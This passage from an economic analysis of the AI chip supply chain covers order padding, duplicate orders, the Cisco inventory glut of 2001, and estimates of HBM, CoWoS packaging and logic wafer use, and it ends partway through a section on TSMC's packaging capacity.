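Suppliers know that buyers may pad their orders, and may discount those orders accordingly. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, showed that when the rule for sharing scarce capacity lets buyers gain by padding, a supplier can end up building more capacity than it would if buyers ordered truthfully. Even then, its capacity will look far too small compared with its padded order book. A memory maker that builds less than its customers ask for may therefore have judged their needs correctly.

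Field data suggest that ration gaming is real but that its effect can be modest. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Huo and Yao, 2019) analysed 1,370 days of transactions for 3,251 products in a chain of 73 stores. When the supplier ran short, stores rushed to stockpile, which raised measures of the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%. Most of the extra variation in orders must have had other causes. Human error may explain some of it, since Croson and Donohue (2006) still found the bullwhip effect in experiments that removed the usual operational causes.

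### Deposits and binding contracts

In the example, a buyer that can cancel freely risks nothing by ordering 90. Suppose the rival orders 60, and each unit costs $40,000 and earns the buyer a $10,000 profit if the buyer needs it. If supply is short, ordering 90 brings the first buyer 10 more useful units, for $100,000 in extra profit. If supply is ample, the buyer is left with 30 units it doesn't need.

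| Terms | Loss on 30 unwanted units | Over-ordering pays if the chance of a shortage is above |
|---|---|---|
| Free cancellation | $0 | 0% |
| 20% deposit, lost on cancellation | $240,000 | 71% |
| No cancellation, resale at half price | $600,000 | 86% |

Deposits and binding contracts weaken the incentive to over-order, but a buyer that feels sure of a shortage will do so anyway. AI companies may well feel that sure, since Nvidia itself expects supply to fall short until at least early 2028.

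Lee and colleagues describe a contract that limits order changes in stages. The buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. It can change the forecast by up to 30% four weeks later, and by up to 15% four weeks after that, when the order becomes binding. A supplier can also allocate scarce goods by past sales instead of current orders, as General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard all did. For AI chips, that rule would favour established hyperscalers over a lab or neocloud that had tripled in size.

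Another option is to split supply equally and offer any unwanted chips to the other buyers. In the example, each buyer gets 50 whether it orders 60 or 90, so it has no reason to exaggerate. But the rule doesn't favour the buyers who would earn most from the chips. Lariviere and Cachon proved that no rule that makes buyers order truthfully also maximises their total profit.

### Duplicate orders

Buyers can also place the same order twice. Armony and Plambeck, in *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment*, modelled a manufacturer that sells through two distributors. When both are out of stock, some customers order from both and cancel the second order when the first arrives. A manufacturer that counts each order as a separate customer overestimates demand by

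*error ÷ true demand = share of customers who double-order × share of time both distributors are out of stock*

If half of customers double-order and both distributors are out of stock 60% of the time, the manufacturer overestimates demand by 30%. Once it adds capacity, stock-outs become rarer and the overestimate shrinks, so part of the demand it built for disappears.

The manufacturer also overestimates how impatient its customers are, because it mistakes cancelled duplicate orders for lost sales. It builds too much capacity in the long run if demand is stable, but it can build too little in the short run, for example when it already has more capacity than demand and adding more is expensive.

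An AI lab could cause the same error by asking three cloud companies to quote for the same 100,000 accelerators. If each company included the lab's request in its forecast to Nvidia, Nvidia would see demand for 300,000. Duplicating a forecast costs nothing, unlike duplicating a signed contract with a minimum payment. This is another reason to discount the forecasts that pointed to a doubling of Nvidia's revenue. Armony and Plambeck note that a manufacturer can spot duplicates if it knows who the final customers are, which is easier when there are few of them.

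### How orders can fall while use rises

Even perfectly honest orders can fall while use is still growing. Accelerators last for years, so a company whose chips are fully used buys new ones mainly to serve additional use:

*new compute ordered = growth in compute needed + replacement of retired chips*

The table follows a company that starts with 100 units of compute and retires none.

| Year | Compute needed at year end | Growth in use | New compute ordered |
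|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100% | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 50% | 100 |
| 3 | 380 | 27% | 80 |

Orders are flat in the second year and fall by 20% in the third, even though use keeps rising. If use grows by *g* in one year, it must grow by *g* ÷ (1 + *g*) the next year for orders to stay level.

The world's AI computing power recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, an increase of 160%. If the compute needed grew by less than 62% the next year, orders for computing power would fall. Because chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, the compute needed would have to grow by about 80% to keep spending level. Even 70% growth would therefore mean lower sales for chip designers. Backlogs could delay the drop, because designers can keep filling earlier orders for a while after new ones slow.

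Forecasting makes the swings larger. Lee and colleagues derived the best order for a buyer that uses recent sales to predict future ones:

*order = latest sales + m × (latest sales − previous sales)*

*m = p × (1 − p^(L+1)) ÷ (1 − p)*

Here *p*, between 0 and 1, is the share of a rise in sales that typically carries over to the next period, and *L* is the lead time in periods. If *p* is 0.9, *m* is 0.9 with no lead time and 3.1 with a lead time of three periods. In the second case, a rise in sales from 100 to 110 leads to an order of 141. If sales then rise to 112, the next order is only 118. The model assumes that sales fluctuate around a stable average, which AI use does not, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Still, orders in the formula become more sensitive to changes in sales as lead times grow, and AI companies have to plan for buildings that take two or three years to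 complete.

An order book also shrinks when suppliers get faster. A cloud company that receives 10,000 accelerators a month and faces a 12-month lead time needs 120,000 on order. If the lead time drops to six months, it needs only 60,000, so it can stop ordering for six months without missing a delivery. The network equipment maker Cisco warned investors in its *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2001 that shorter lead times could reduce its backlog.

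### Cisco in 2000 and 2001

Cisco had recently taken one of the largest inventory losses in the history of the technology industry. It made an estimated 70% of the routers that directed internet traffic. In the quarter to October 2000, it reported sales 66% higher than a year earlier, and in September its backlog of orders for shipment within 120 days was $3.83 billion. Components were scarce, so Cisco stocked up on parts and committed to buying more.

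| Quarter ending | Sales | Change from previous quarter | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | $5.72 billion | +16% | $1.23 billion |
| October 2000 | $6.52 billion | +14% | about $1.96 billion |
| January 2001 | $6.75 billion | +4% | $2.53 billion |
| April 2001 | $4.73 billion | −30% | written down |

The first warning sign was Cisco's inventory, which rose by almost 60% in the October quarter, while sales rose by 14%. According to Cisco's *Form 10-Q* (2001), raw materials alone rose from $145 million to $941 million in the six months to January, and an item called "inventory financing", probably money to help manufacturers buy parts, rose from $25 million to $645 million. These figures were hard to interpret at the time, because a company that expected fast growth and scarce parts would also have built up stocks.

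CIOL's *Cisco Q2 earnings, sales miss expectations* reports that John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, said customers' spending slowed sharply in mid-December. The company still expected sales to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the next quarter and to rise 40% over the full year, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Cisco misses earnings forecast*. Instead, sales fell 30% in the quarter and rose only 18% over the year. Component shortages had eased by February, which would also have given customers a reason to cancel duplicate orders.

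In April 2001 Cisco took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory, which it attributed to a "sudden and significant decrease in demand" (*Exhibit 13*, 2001). The charge also covered purchase commitments, some of which Cisco later settled for $129 million less than it had set aside. By September 2001 its backlog had fallen to $2.03 billion, 40% less than a year earlier on the same 90-day definition.

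In MHL News' *Invisible Duplicate Orders Impact Sales Forecasts*, Erica Plambeck says Cisco expected high demand to continue because it failed to allow for duplicate orders in its backlog. Cisco's filings give some support to this. In September 2000 the company warned that customers facing long lead times might cancel orders. A year later it added that they might "place the same orders within our various sales channels".

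That does not show how much of the loss came from duplicates. Armony and Plambeck prove with a model that duplicates can cause such an error, but Cisco published no count of them. Real demand also fell severely. CFO, a business magazine, lists Nortel, Lucent, Corning and JDS Uniphase among the companies that wrote down large inventories in the first half of 2001. Better data would not necessarily have saved Cisco. Chambers had great faith in software that tracked orders closely, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001), but it could not predict which orders customers would still want in three months.

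Goncalves's *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (2002) describes how Intel was short of Pentium III processors in November 1999 and planned to open a new plant early the next year. Intel later blamed weak revenue partly on large customers cancelling their orders.

### Nvidia and the memory makers in 2022 and 2023

Nvidia had its own glut in 2022. Gamers and cryptocurrency miners had bought graphics cards faster than the company could supply them, and by January 2022 it had promised its suppliers about $9 billion, more than three times its quarterly cost of revenue. Retail prices began falling in early 2022, while Nvidia's sales were still rising. In May the company forecast revenue of $8.1 billion for the following quarter, but it took in only $6.7 billion because gaming revenue fell 44% in three months.

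Nvidia set aside $2.17 billion for excess inventory and purchase obligations in its accounts for the year to January 2023, partly for data centre chips after demand in China weakened. It also sold distributors fewer gaming cards than they were reselling, so they could reduce their stock. Nvidia's gaming sales therefore understated what gamers were buying in those months, after overstating it while distributors were building up stock.

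The memory makers' slump was deeper. PC and phone makers had stockpiled memory during the pandemic and began to run down their stocks in 2022. Here too, a price was the first sign, with spot prices for memory already falling when Micron's quarterly revenue peaked at $8.6 billion in the spring of 2022. Three quarters later its revenue was 57% lower, at $3.7 billion, and it wrote down its inventory by $1.4 billion. SK hynix decided to cut its investment by more than half, then made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion) in 2023.

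Micron said in late 2021 that annual agreements covered about three quarters of its revenue, up from a tenth five years earlier, which made its order book look secure. But these agreements generally set volumes and left prices open, and customers with full warehouses negotiated both down. Memory makers therefore have good reason to ask for firmer terms before they build new factories for AI.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

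AI orders are harder to abandon than Cisco's were, because the contracts in the cloud companies' backlogs are binding, while Cisco let customers cancel without significant penalty. Padding is therefore less likely in those contracts than in orders to Nvidia, some of which customers can delay or cancel.

Nvidia also has far fewer buyers than Cisco had. No customer made up 10% of Cisco's sales, while three direct customers accounted for 44% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027. Nvidia can ask each large buyer where it plans to install its chips, which makes duplicate orders easier to find. But if one large buyer changes its plans, Nvidia can lose as many orders as it would if hundreds of small customers cut back at once, which is unlikely to happen.

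The biggest difference from 2000 is that customers now use more of the equipment they buy. Telecom companies had laid far more optical fibre than they needed, and Cisco listed its customers' spare network capacity as a business risk only after the crash. AI companies were still paying a premium for short-term compute in late 2026. Current use therefore justifies the chips already installed, but not necessarily those due in 2028.

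Nvidia's supply commitments look much more like Cisco's. Like Cisco, Nvidia lets its manufacturing partners buy parts according to criteria it sets, but it has committed to far more relative to its size. Cisco's $2.25 billion charge equaled 87% of one quarter's cost of sales. The same share of Nvidia's quarterly cost of sales would be about $25 billion, and its commitments equal more than three years of those costs at the current rate.

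Cisco also financed its customers. In January 2001 it had about $1.2 billion outstanding in leases and structured loans, or 17% of a quarter's sales. Nvidia's maximum exposure to guarantees alone is slightly more than a quarter's revenue. Nvidia pays only if a customer defaults, whereas Cisco had already provided its money. Even so, defaults by AI customers could cost Nvidia more, relative to its sales, than Cisco stood to lose on its leases and loans.

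Binding contracts also change where a glut would appear first. When Cisco's customers stopped buying, its sales fell within a quarter. A cloud company that can't cancel its orders would have to keep accepting chips after its own customers' growth had slowed, so short-term chip rental prices would fall while Nvidia was still reporting record revenue.

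## Estimates of the memory, packaging and wafers that AI chips consume

Companies report most orders and purchase commitments in dollars, which don't show how many wafers or memory stacks the chips need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates the components used in chips from the American designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The estimates cover advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM, but not servers or networking equipment.

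### From chips sold to parts used

Epoch AI starts with the number of chips that each designer sold in a quarter, then shifts those sales back by the production lags, according to its *Methodology*. The lag for logic is 10 weeks of a 13-week quarter, so Epoch AI assigns 10/13 of the logic (77%) to the quarter before the sale. The lag for packaging and HBM is eight weeks, and Epoch AI assigns two thirds of both to the earlier quarter. If Nvidia sold 900,000 chips in the third quarter, the packaging and memory for 600,000 of them would count towards the second quarter.

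The next step adds chips that a designer has made but not sold. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI estimates the value of the AI chips in their inventory and divides it by the cost of making one chip. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. These chips had used packaging capacity and 99 million gigabytes of HBM, which an estimate based on sales alone would omit. Google and Amazon don't report this inventory, so Epoch AI projects their early 2026 production to estimate what they used in late 2025.

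Epoch AI then converts chips into parts:

*logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)*

*CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)*

*HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ share of packages that work*

Packaging failures appear in all three formulas because they waste logic and memory too.

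### How much the world produces

Each designer's share is its use divided by world supply. Manufacturers don't publish supply in a convenient form, so Epoch AI estimates it differently for each part.

For logic, Epoch AI estimates wafer supply from TSMC's revenue for each generation of its manufacturing process. Generations have names such as "5 nm" and "3 nm", with smaller numbers for newer processes. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC's 3 nm wafers brought in $8.01 billion. At an estimated $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's 3 nm capacity, which makes world supply about 445,000 wafers for the quarter. Adding the same calculation for the 5 nm family, which includes the 4 nm process used for Blackwell, brings the total for 2025 to about 3.8 million wafers.

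TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity. Industry analysts put it at 35,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes steady growth in between. The midpoints of these ranges give an average of 53,750 wafers a month, or about 645,000 for 2025.

Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars. Micron put the world market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To split these totals into quarters, Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share, as estimated by Counterpoint Research. For example, if a supplier sold $6 billion of HBM and had 60% of the market, the whole market would be $10 billion.

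Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times, according to its *FAQ*. Each run draws a random value for every uncertain input from a plausible range. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the error range. Epoch AI says the first version of the model drew each value independently, so a high value for one input often offset a low value for another. The true error could be larger than this range if several inputs are wrong in the same direction.

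### The B200 as an example

TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a physical examination of a B200 from a Supermicro server. The chip contained two logic dies, each close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, and eight stacks of HBM from SK hynix.

Epoch AI puts each die at about 800 square millimetres. A 300 mm wafer with an unusable 3 mm edge has a usable diameter of 294 mm and an area of about 67,900 square millimetres. A common approximation subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge:

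*dies per wafer ≈ 67,900 ÷ 800 − (3.14 × 294) ÷ √(2 × 800) ≈ 85 − 23 = 62*

Epoch AI assumes in its central case that 60% of the dies work (range 40% to 70%). At that rate, a wafer yields 37 good dies, enough for about 18.6 chips. At $17,000 per wafer, the logic for each chip costs about $910, which agrees with the $900 in Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

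Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of B200 packages succeed. At 80%, the middle of this range, one logic wafer supplies about 15 finished chips, and so does one CoWoS wafer. The type of CoWoS wafer that Blackwell uses costs about $17,000, so packaging costs about $1,100 per finished chip. Each chip has 192 gigabytes of HBM at about $15 per gigabyte, or $2,880 in all. Including the memory lost in failed packages, each finished chip uses about $3,600 of HBM.

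| Part | Needed for 1 million B200s | World supply in 2025 | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 67,000 | 3.8 million | 2% |
| CoWoS wafers | 65,000 | 645,000 | 10% |
| HBM | $3.6 billion | $35 billion | 10% |

A million B200s need about as many logic wafers as CoWoS wafers. They use a much smaller share of the logic wafer supply because the world produces six times as many logic wafers as CoWoS wafers, most of them for phones, PCs and other products.

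### Why packaging and memory were the limits in 2025

Epoch AI first estimated that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM (by value) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. A later version of the model gives about 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. Much of the drop in the logic share comes from a higher estimate of wafer supply. Epoch AI had initially assumed a lag of 16 weeks, so it compared the year's chips with wafers from an earlier period, when TSMC was making fewer, and estimated supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. Using 3.8 million instead would by itself reduce the logic share from 12% to about 10.5%.

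To make twice as many chips that year, the four designers would have needed about 180% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply. They already used nearly all of both, so outbidding other customers would not have helped much, and TSMC and the memory makers would have had to expand first. The designers would also have needed about a quarter of the world's advanced logic wafers, but they could have obtained those by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. Nvidia could have afforded to pay much more for logic, which accounts for only about $900 of a B200 that sells for at least $30,000.

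Few other products use HBM, so AI chips would take most of it even in a glut. A high share therefore doesn't prove that a part is scarce. Suppliers' sales and customers' offers are better evidence. TSMC's chief executive said CoWoS was sold out through 2025 and into 2026, and SK hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make. Some large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines.

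Logic has constrained AI chip supply less than packaging and memory since at least 2023. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) reported that TSMC was using less than 70% of its 5 nm capacity because demand for phones and PCs was weak. Nvidia could easily get more wafers, but CoWoS packaging and HBM had no spare capacity. TSMC's logic factories were much busier by 2025, though AI companies could still take capacity from other customers.

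Packaging was tightest around the start of 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to 83% in the second quarter as TSMC expanded capacity. Their share of HBM rose from 64% in late 2024 to 97% a year later. Epoch AI calls HBM "perhaps the most binding constraint" on AI chip production as of late 2025.

These averages can be misleading. CoWoS looked less scarce from the second quarter of 2025 as unused stock of an older version built up, but supply of the version that Blackwell needs was still tight. In late 2024 Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before American export restrictions took effect at the end of the year, so the third of the world's HBM that the four American designers did not use was not all surplus. By one estimate, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December alone.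 Epoch AI values these at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, at least half the value of the HBM that the four designers did not use that quarter.

Nvidia gained the most when China could no longer buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its share of the world's HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, and the value of the HBM it used almost tripled to $24.3 billion, while the whole market doubled. Some of Nvidia's growth that year therefore came from taking a larger share of supply. That can't continue for long, because other buyers used only 31% of the world's HBM in 2025.

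### Why memory makes up more of the cost

The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates how each component's share changed:

| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
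| Logic | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

Each range shows how far a component's share could move if only that component's cost were uncertain. Memory's two ranges don't overlap, so its share probably did rise, but packaging's ranges do overlap, so the fall in its share is less certain. If all the cost estimates are wrong at once, in the least favourable directions, memory's ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and also overlap.

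Most of the increase in memory's share of cost in Epoch AI's figures, from 52% to 63%, comes from chips containing more memory rather than from scarcity raising its price. If the amount per chip had stayed the same, the price per gigabyte would have had to rise 57% relative to the cost of the other parts to produce that increase. Epoch AI's price assumptions differ by much less, at $12 to $15 per gigabyte for HBM2e, an older generation, and $14 to $17 for HBM3E, which the B200 uses. Meanwhile, the amount of memory per chip more than tripled between the H100 and the B300.

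The model could easily miss an effect of scarcity, though, because it sets prices by generation of memory. If SK hynix had charged more for the same HBM3E late in the year, little of the increase would show up in the estimate. Long contracts can also delay price rises. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) found in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that by March 2026 ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM sold under existing contracts, or more so. They expected customers to pay more for additional HBM, especially in negotiations for 2027. Scarcity may therefore account for more of any later rise in memory's share than it did in 2025.

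Cost shares say little about which part limits production. Packaging was scarcest in early 2025, yet it cost much less than memory.

### Where the estimates could be wrong

The number of chips is the least certain input for some designers. To estimate Google's TPUs in early 2026, Epoch AI started with Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in quarterly AI revenue. It subtracted 40% for networking chips, assumed that Google accounted for 85% of the rest, and converted the remaining $5.5 billion into 441,000 TPUs, with a range of 261,000 to 628,000. Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and H200 together, although the H200 has 76% more memory. Epoch AI therefore infers the mix from six pieces of public information, such as news reports of when deliveries began.

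Such estimates can change a lot when better data appears. In March 2026, Epoch AI reduced its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after replacing its own inferences about one large project with figures from Amazon, according to its *Changelog*. A similar error in the HBM estimates would not affect the main result much if it were for Amazon, which used only about 6% of the world's HBM in 2025, but it would if it were for Nvidia.

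Timing is also uncertain. Patel and colleagues describe how TSMC stores nearly finished wafers until a customer needs them, so these wafers use factory capacity much earlier than the 10-week lag implies. Epoch AI also estimates what Nvidia used in 2025 from the company's inventory in late January 2026, so it probably counts some January production in the previous quarter, which could exaggerate the 97% figure for HBM. Such errors mostly move production from one quarter to another, so annual totals are more reliable than quarterly ones.

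The packaging estimate depends on analysts' figures for capacity. In the first quarter of 2025, estimated use was so close to estimated supply that in many simulation runs the four designers used more CoWoS than existed. Outside estimates of use are fairly similar to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use in 2024 at 192,000 CoWoS wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. For 2025, it estimated 96,000 for Broadcom, which makes chips for Google and other customers, while Epoch AI estimated 81,000 for Google's TPUs alone. Figures from the website SemiWiki for AMD's and Google's shares are also close to Epoch AI's, but they are weaker support because Epoch AI took some of its capacity figures from SemiWiki.

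Measuring HBM in dollars makes a price rise look like an increase in supply. If memory makers raised prices by 20% and shipped the same amount of memory, the market would grow from $35 billion to $42 billion. If Epoch AI still valued the designers' memory at $31.5 billion, using the old prices, their share would appear to fall from 90% to 75%. The shortage would seem to have eased, even though the designers were using just as much of the supply as before. This matters more for 2026, when memory prices rose sharply, than for the years the estimates cover.

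### Comparing wafer counts

Epoch AI compared its count of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025 with SemiAnalysis's count. The last column below shows the average wafer price at which the two counts would agree, calculated by dividing TSMC's revenue by SemiAnalysis's count.

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Price at which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
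| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's count is 4% to 13% higher, perhaps because it assumes a price of $20,000 all year, while the actual average depends on which customers buy and which version of the process they use. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026) cites a newspaper report that TSMC was producing 120,000 to 130,000 of these wafers a month at the end of 2025. That is 360,000 to 390,000 a quarter, which also suggests that Epoch AI's count is slightly high.

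Using SemiAnalysis's count would raise the four designers' share of logic only slightly, from 10% to about 10.3%, because 3 nm wafers make up just over a third of the logic supply. But this check covers only logic, where AI's share would be small even if the estimate were far off. For HBM, the research firm TrendForce estimated that the same four companies used 95% of the 2025 supply by value, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 90%.

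### The move to 3 nm in 2026

Logic became much scarcer for AI companies in 2026, when Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 joined Google's TPUv7 on TSMC's 3 nm process. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's estimates still ended with 2025, according to its *AI chip components documentation*. Other firms made forecasts for 2026 in the spring.

Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reports 36% for 2026, up from 5% in 2025. The higher forecast includes the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI systems, and the lower one may not. Neither is comparable with Epoch AI's 12% estimate, which also covers the 5 nm family and counts only accelerators.

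Both forecasts imply that AI companies will find it harder to get more logic by outbidding other buyers, because fewer wafers will be left to bid for. Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026. If phone makers gave up a quarter of these, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. That is about six GPUs per wafer, compared with 15 for the B200, perhaps because the estimate includes wafers for the other 3 nm chips that each GPU needs.

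Analysts disagreed about how scarce packaging still was. Chiam and colleagues thought the CoWoS shortage was easing and that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its supply of logic wafers could fill. In April, TrendForce (2026) still described the shortage as severe and expected it to start to ease only slightly by 2027. Some customers had turned to other packaging companies or to Intel's own process.

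More logic would also require more memory. At 288 gigabytes each, 700,000 extra Rubins would need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM, slightly more than the amount in a million B200s. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027.

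## Manufacturers' plans for memory, packaging and wafers

Supply after 2026 depends largely on factories that companies have already planned, because a memory factory begun in late 2026 would produce little before 2029. Manufacturers have published opening dates for most of these factories. Their claims about demand deserve more caution, because customers who fear a shortage pay more and sign longer contracts.

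### Why HBM takes memory from phones and PCs

HBM is a type of DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers. Memory makers use the same wafer capacity for HBM and ordinary DRAM, so making more HBM usually leaves less capacity for ordinary DRAM. In Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research estimates that a gigabyte of HBM can take "three or four times as many wafers" as a gigabyte of DDR5, the usual memory in new PCs and servers. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, puts the ratio at about three for HBM3E.

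HBM chips are larger than standard DRAM chips of the same capacity, partly because thousands of vertical connections take up space on them. Makers also lose chips in stacking, where one bad layer can ruin the rest. If each layer has a 98% chance of success, about 85% of eight-layer stacks will work, but only about 78% of 12-layer stacks.

In October 2025 HBM made up only about 20% of SK hynix's DRAM shipments, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*. If that share refers to gigabytes, and a gigabyte of HBM needs three times the wafer area,

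*HBM's share of wafers = (20 × 3) ÷ (20 × 3 + 80) ≈ 43%*

If a company in this position makes 50% more HBM while its wafer capacity grows by 25%, its output of ordinary memory can rise by only 6%. With no new capacity, that output would fall by almost 38%. The constraint is less severe for a maker that devotes less of its output to HBM.

This is already affecting phone and PC buyers. According to 鲍's *美光电话会*, Micron said on its 30 September 2026 earnings call that unit sales of phones and PCs might fall by a double-digit percentage this year. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that Micron's client business was its only business unit to ship less memory that quarter, yet it earned an 88% margin.

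Such margins also weaken the incentive to make HBM. Micron has agreed on much higher HBM prices for 2027, which narrow the gap, but ordinary DRAM still earns more. A maker that cared only about next quarter's profit might move wafers away from HBM. AI companies therefore have to pay more for HBM or commit makers to long contracts, and they are doing both.

### What the memory makers have already sold

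SK hynix said in October 2026 that it had effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. That claim includes deals still under negotiation. Signed long-term contracts with 14 customers cover at least half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. It plans to keep roughly that proportion under contract and use the rest flexibly, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*. The sold-out claim is therefore a forecast for much of the output, although SK hynix has settled its HBM prices and volumes for 2027.

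A year earlier, SK hynix had expected the HBM shortage to last through 2027. It now expects the shortage to last about two years longer.

Customers are asking SK hynix for more than twice the HBM it can supply. Some of those requests may be inflated, and the same customers may also be asking Samsung and Micron. Stronger evidence of real demand is that SK hynix is preparing for some customers to move from 12-layer stacks of HBM4 to eight-layer stacks of its successor, HBM4E. With chips of the same capacity, an eight-layer stack holds a third less memory, but the same number of chips makes 50% more stacks. A buyer that was only exaggerating its needs would have no reason to accept less memory per accelerator.

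By September, customers had committed to buy more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output, and most of its negotiations were already about 2028. The company expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Micron also said it could see no point at which supply and demand would balance, even counting the new factory space the whole industry plans.

Micron's contracts have changed since the last glut, when they generally fixed volumes but not prices. In June Micron disclosed 16 five-year "take-or-pay" agreements, which oblige customers to pay for an agreed volume whether or not they take it. By September it had 26 agreements. According to Micron, set pricing rules, most with a minimum and a maximum price, cover about three quarters of the expected revenue, and it will periodically negotiate the rest with customers at market prices. This account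 is less strict than that of Fortune (2026), which described the pricing of the June agreements as rigid.

Customers have backed these agreements with $32 billion of financial commitments, mostly cash deposits, equal to about a fifth of the roughly $150 billion of contracted revenue that Micron has yet to earn. A deposit of that size would not stop a buyer who felt sure of a shortage from over-ordering, but take-or-pay terms make the buyer liable for the rest as well.

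At the current rate, however, Micron would earn $150 billion in less than three quarters, while the agreements run for years. The $150 billion total may be low because it counts only minimum prices. If so, the agreements protect Micron against a collapse in sales but not a large fall in profits.

### When new memory factories will produce

All three HBM makers are adding factories. Samsung decided in November 2025 to build a fifth line at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. Bernstein believes the company overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

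| Site | Expected milestone |
|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| Micron, Singapore (HBM packaging) | First output in early 2027 |
| SK hynix, Yongin | First cleanroom by February 2027 |
| Micron, Idaho, first factory | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | Significant shipments in mid-2027 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, fifth line | Start of operation in 2028 |
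| Micron, Japan, expansion | First output in late 2028 |
| Micron, Idaho, second factory | First wafers in late 2028 |
| Micron, New York | First wafers in 2030 |

The shortage will ease later than these dates suggest. Micron says a new factory usually needs several quarters after its first output to add much supply, so its first Idaho factory won't add much until 2028. The Yongin date, from *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027* (Han, 2026), is only for the cleanroom, the dust-free space where SK hynix will install its machines. Micron's expansion in Japan will help it move to a newer process, so the expansion may increase output per wafer more than the number of wafers.

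Expanding an existing site takes less time than building on a new one. Micron broke ground on an expansion in Japan in the summer of 2026 and expects output in a little over two years. Its first New York factory, on a new site, was already under construction when work began in Japan but will not produce wafers until 2030.

In June, SK hynix announced plans to spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) at three Korean sites over the coming decades, and brought the Yongin timetable forward by 12 years. The company warned that even this would not meet projected AI demand, according to Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*. In August, it made a firmer commitment of $38.1 billion to new factories in Yongin and Cheongju, as Lilly (2026) reported in *SK Hynix Bets $38B On New Fabs*.

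Micron expects capital expenditure of about $25 billion in the six months to early 2027 and more in the following six months. Most of the increase will pay for buildings rather than machines. The buildings won't add to memory output until Micron installs machines in them, but if demand holds up, the slowest step in expanding production will already be done.

### How much packaging TSMC can add

One set of estimates puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, while TrendForce projects 120,000 to 130,000. In July the Japanese bank Mizuho raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026).

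If capacity started the year at about 70,000 wafers a month and rose steadily, these forecasts would give the following totals:

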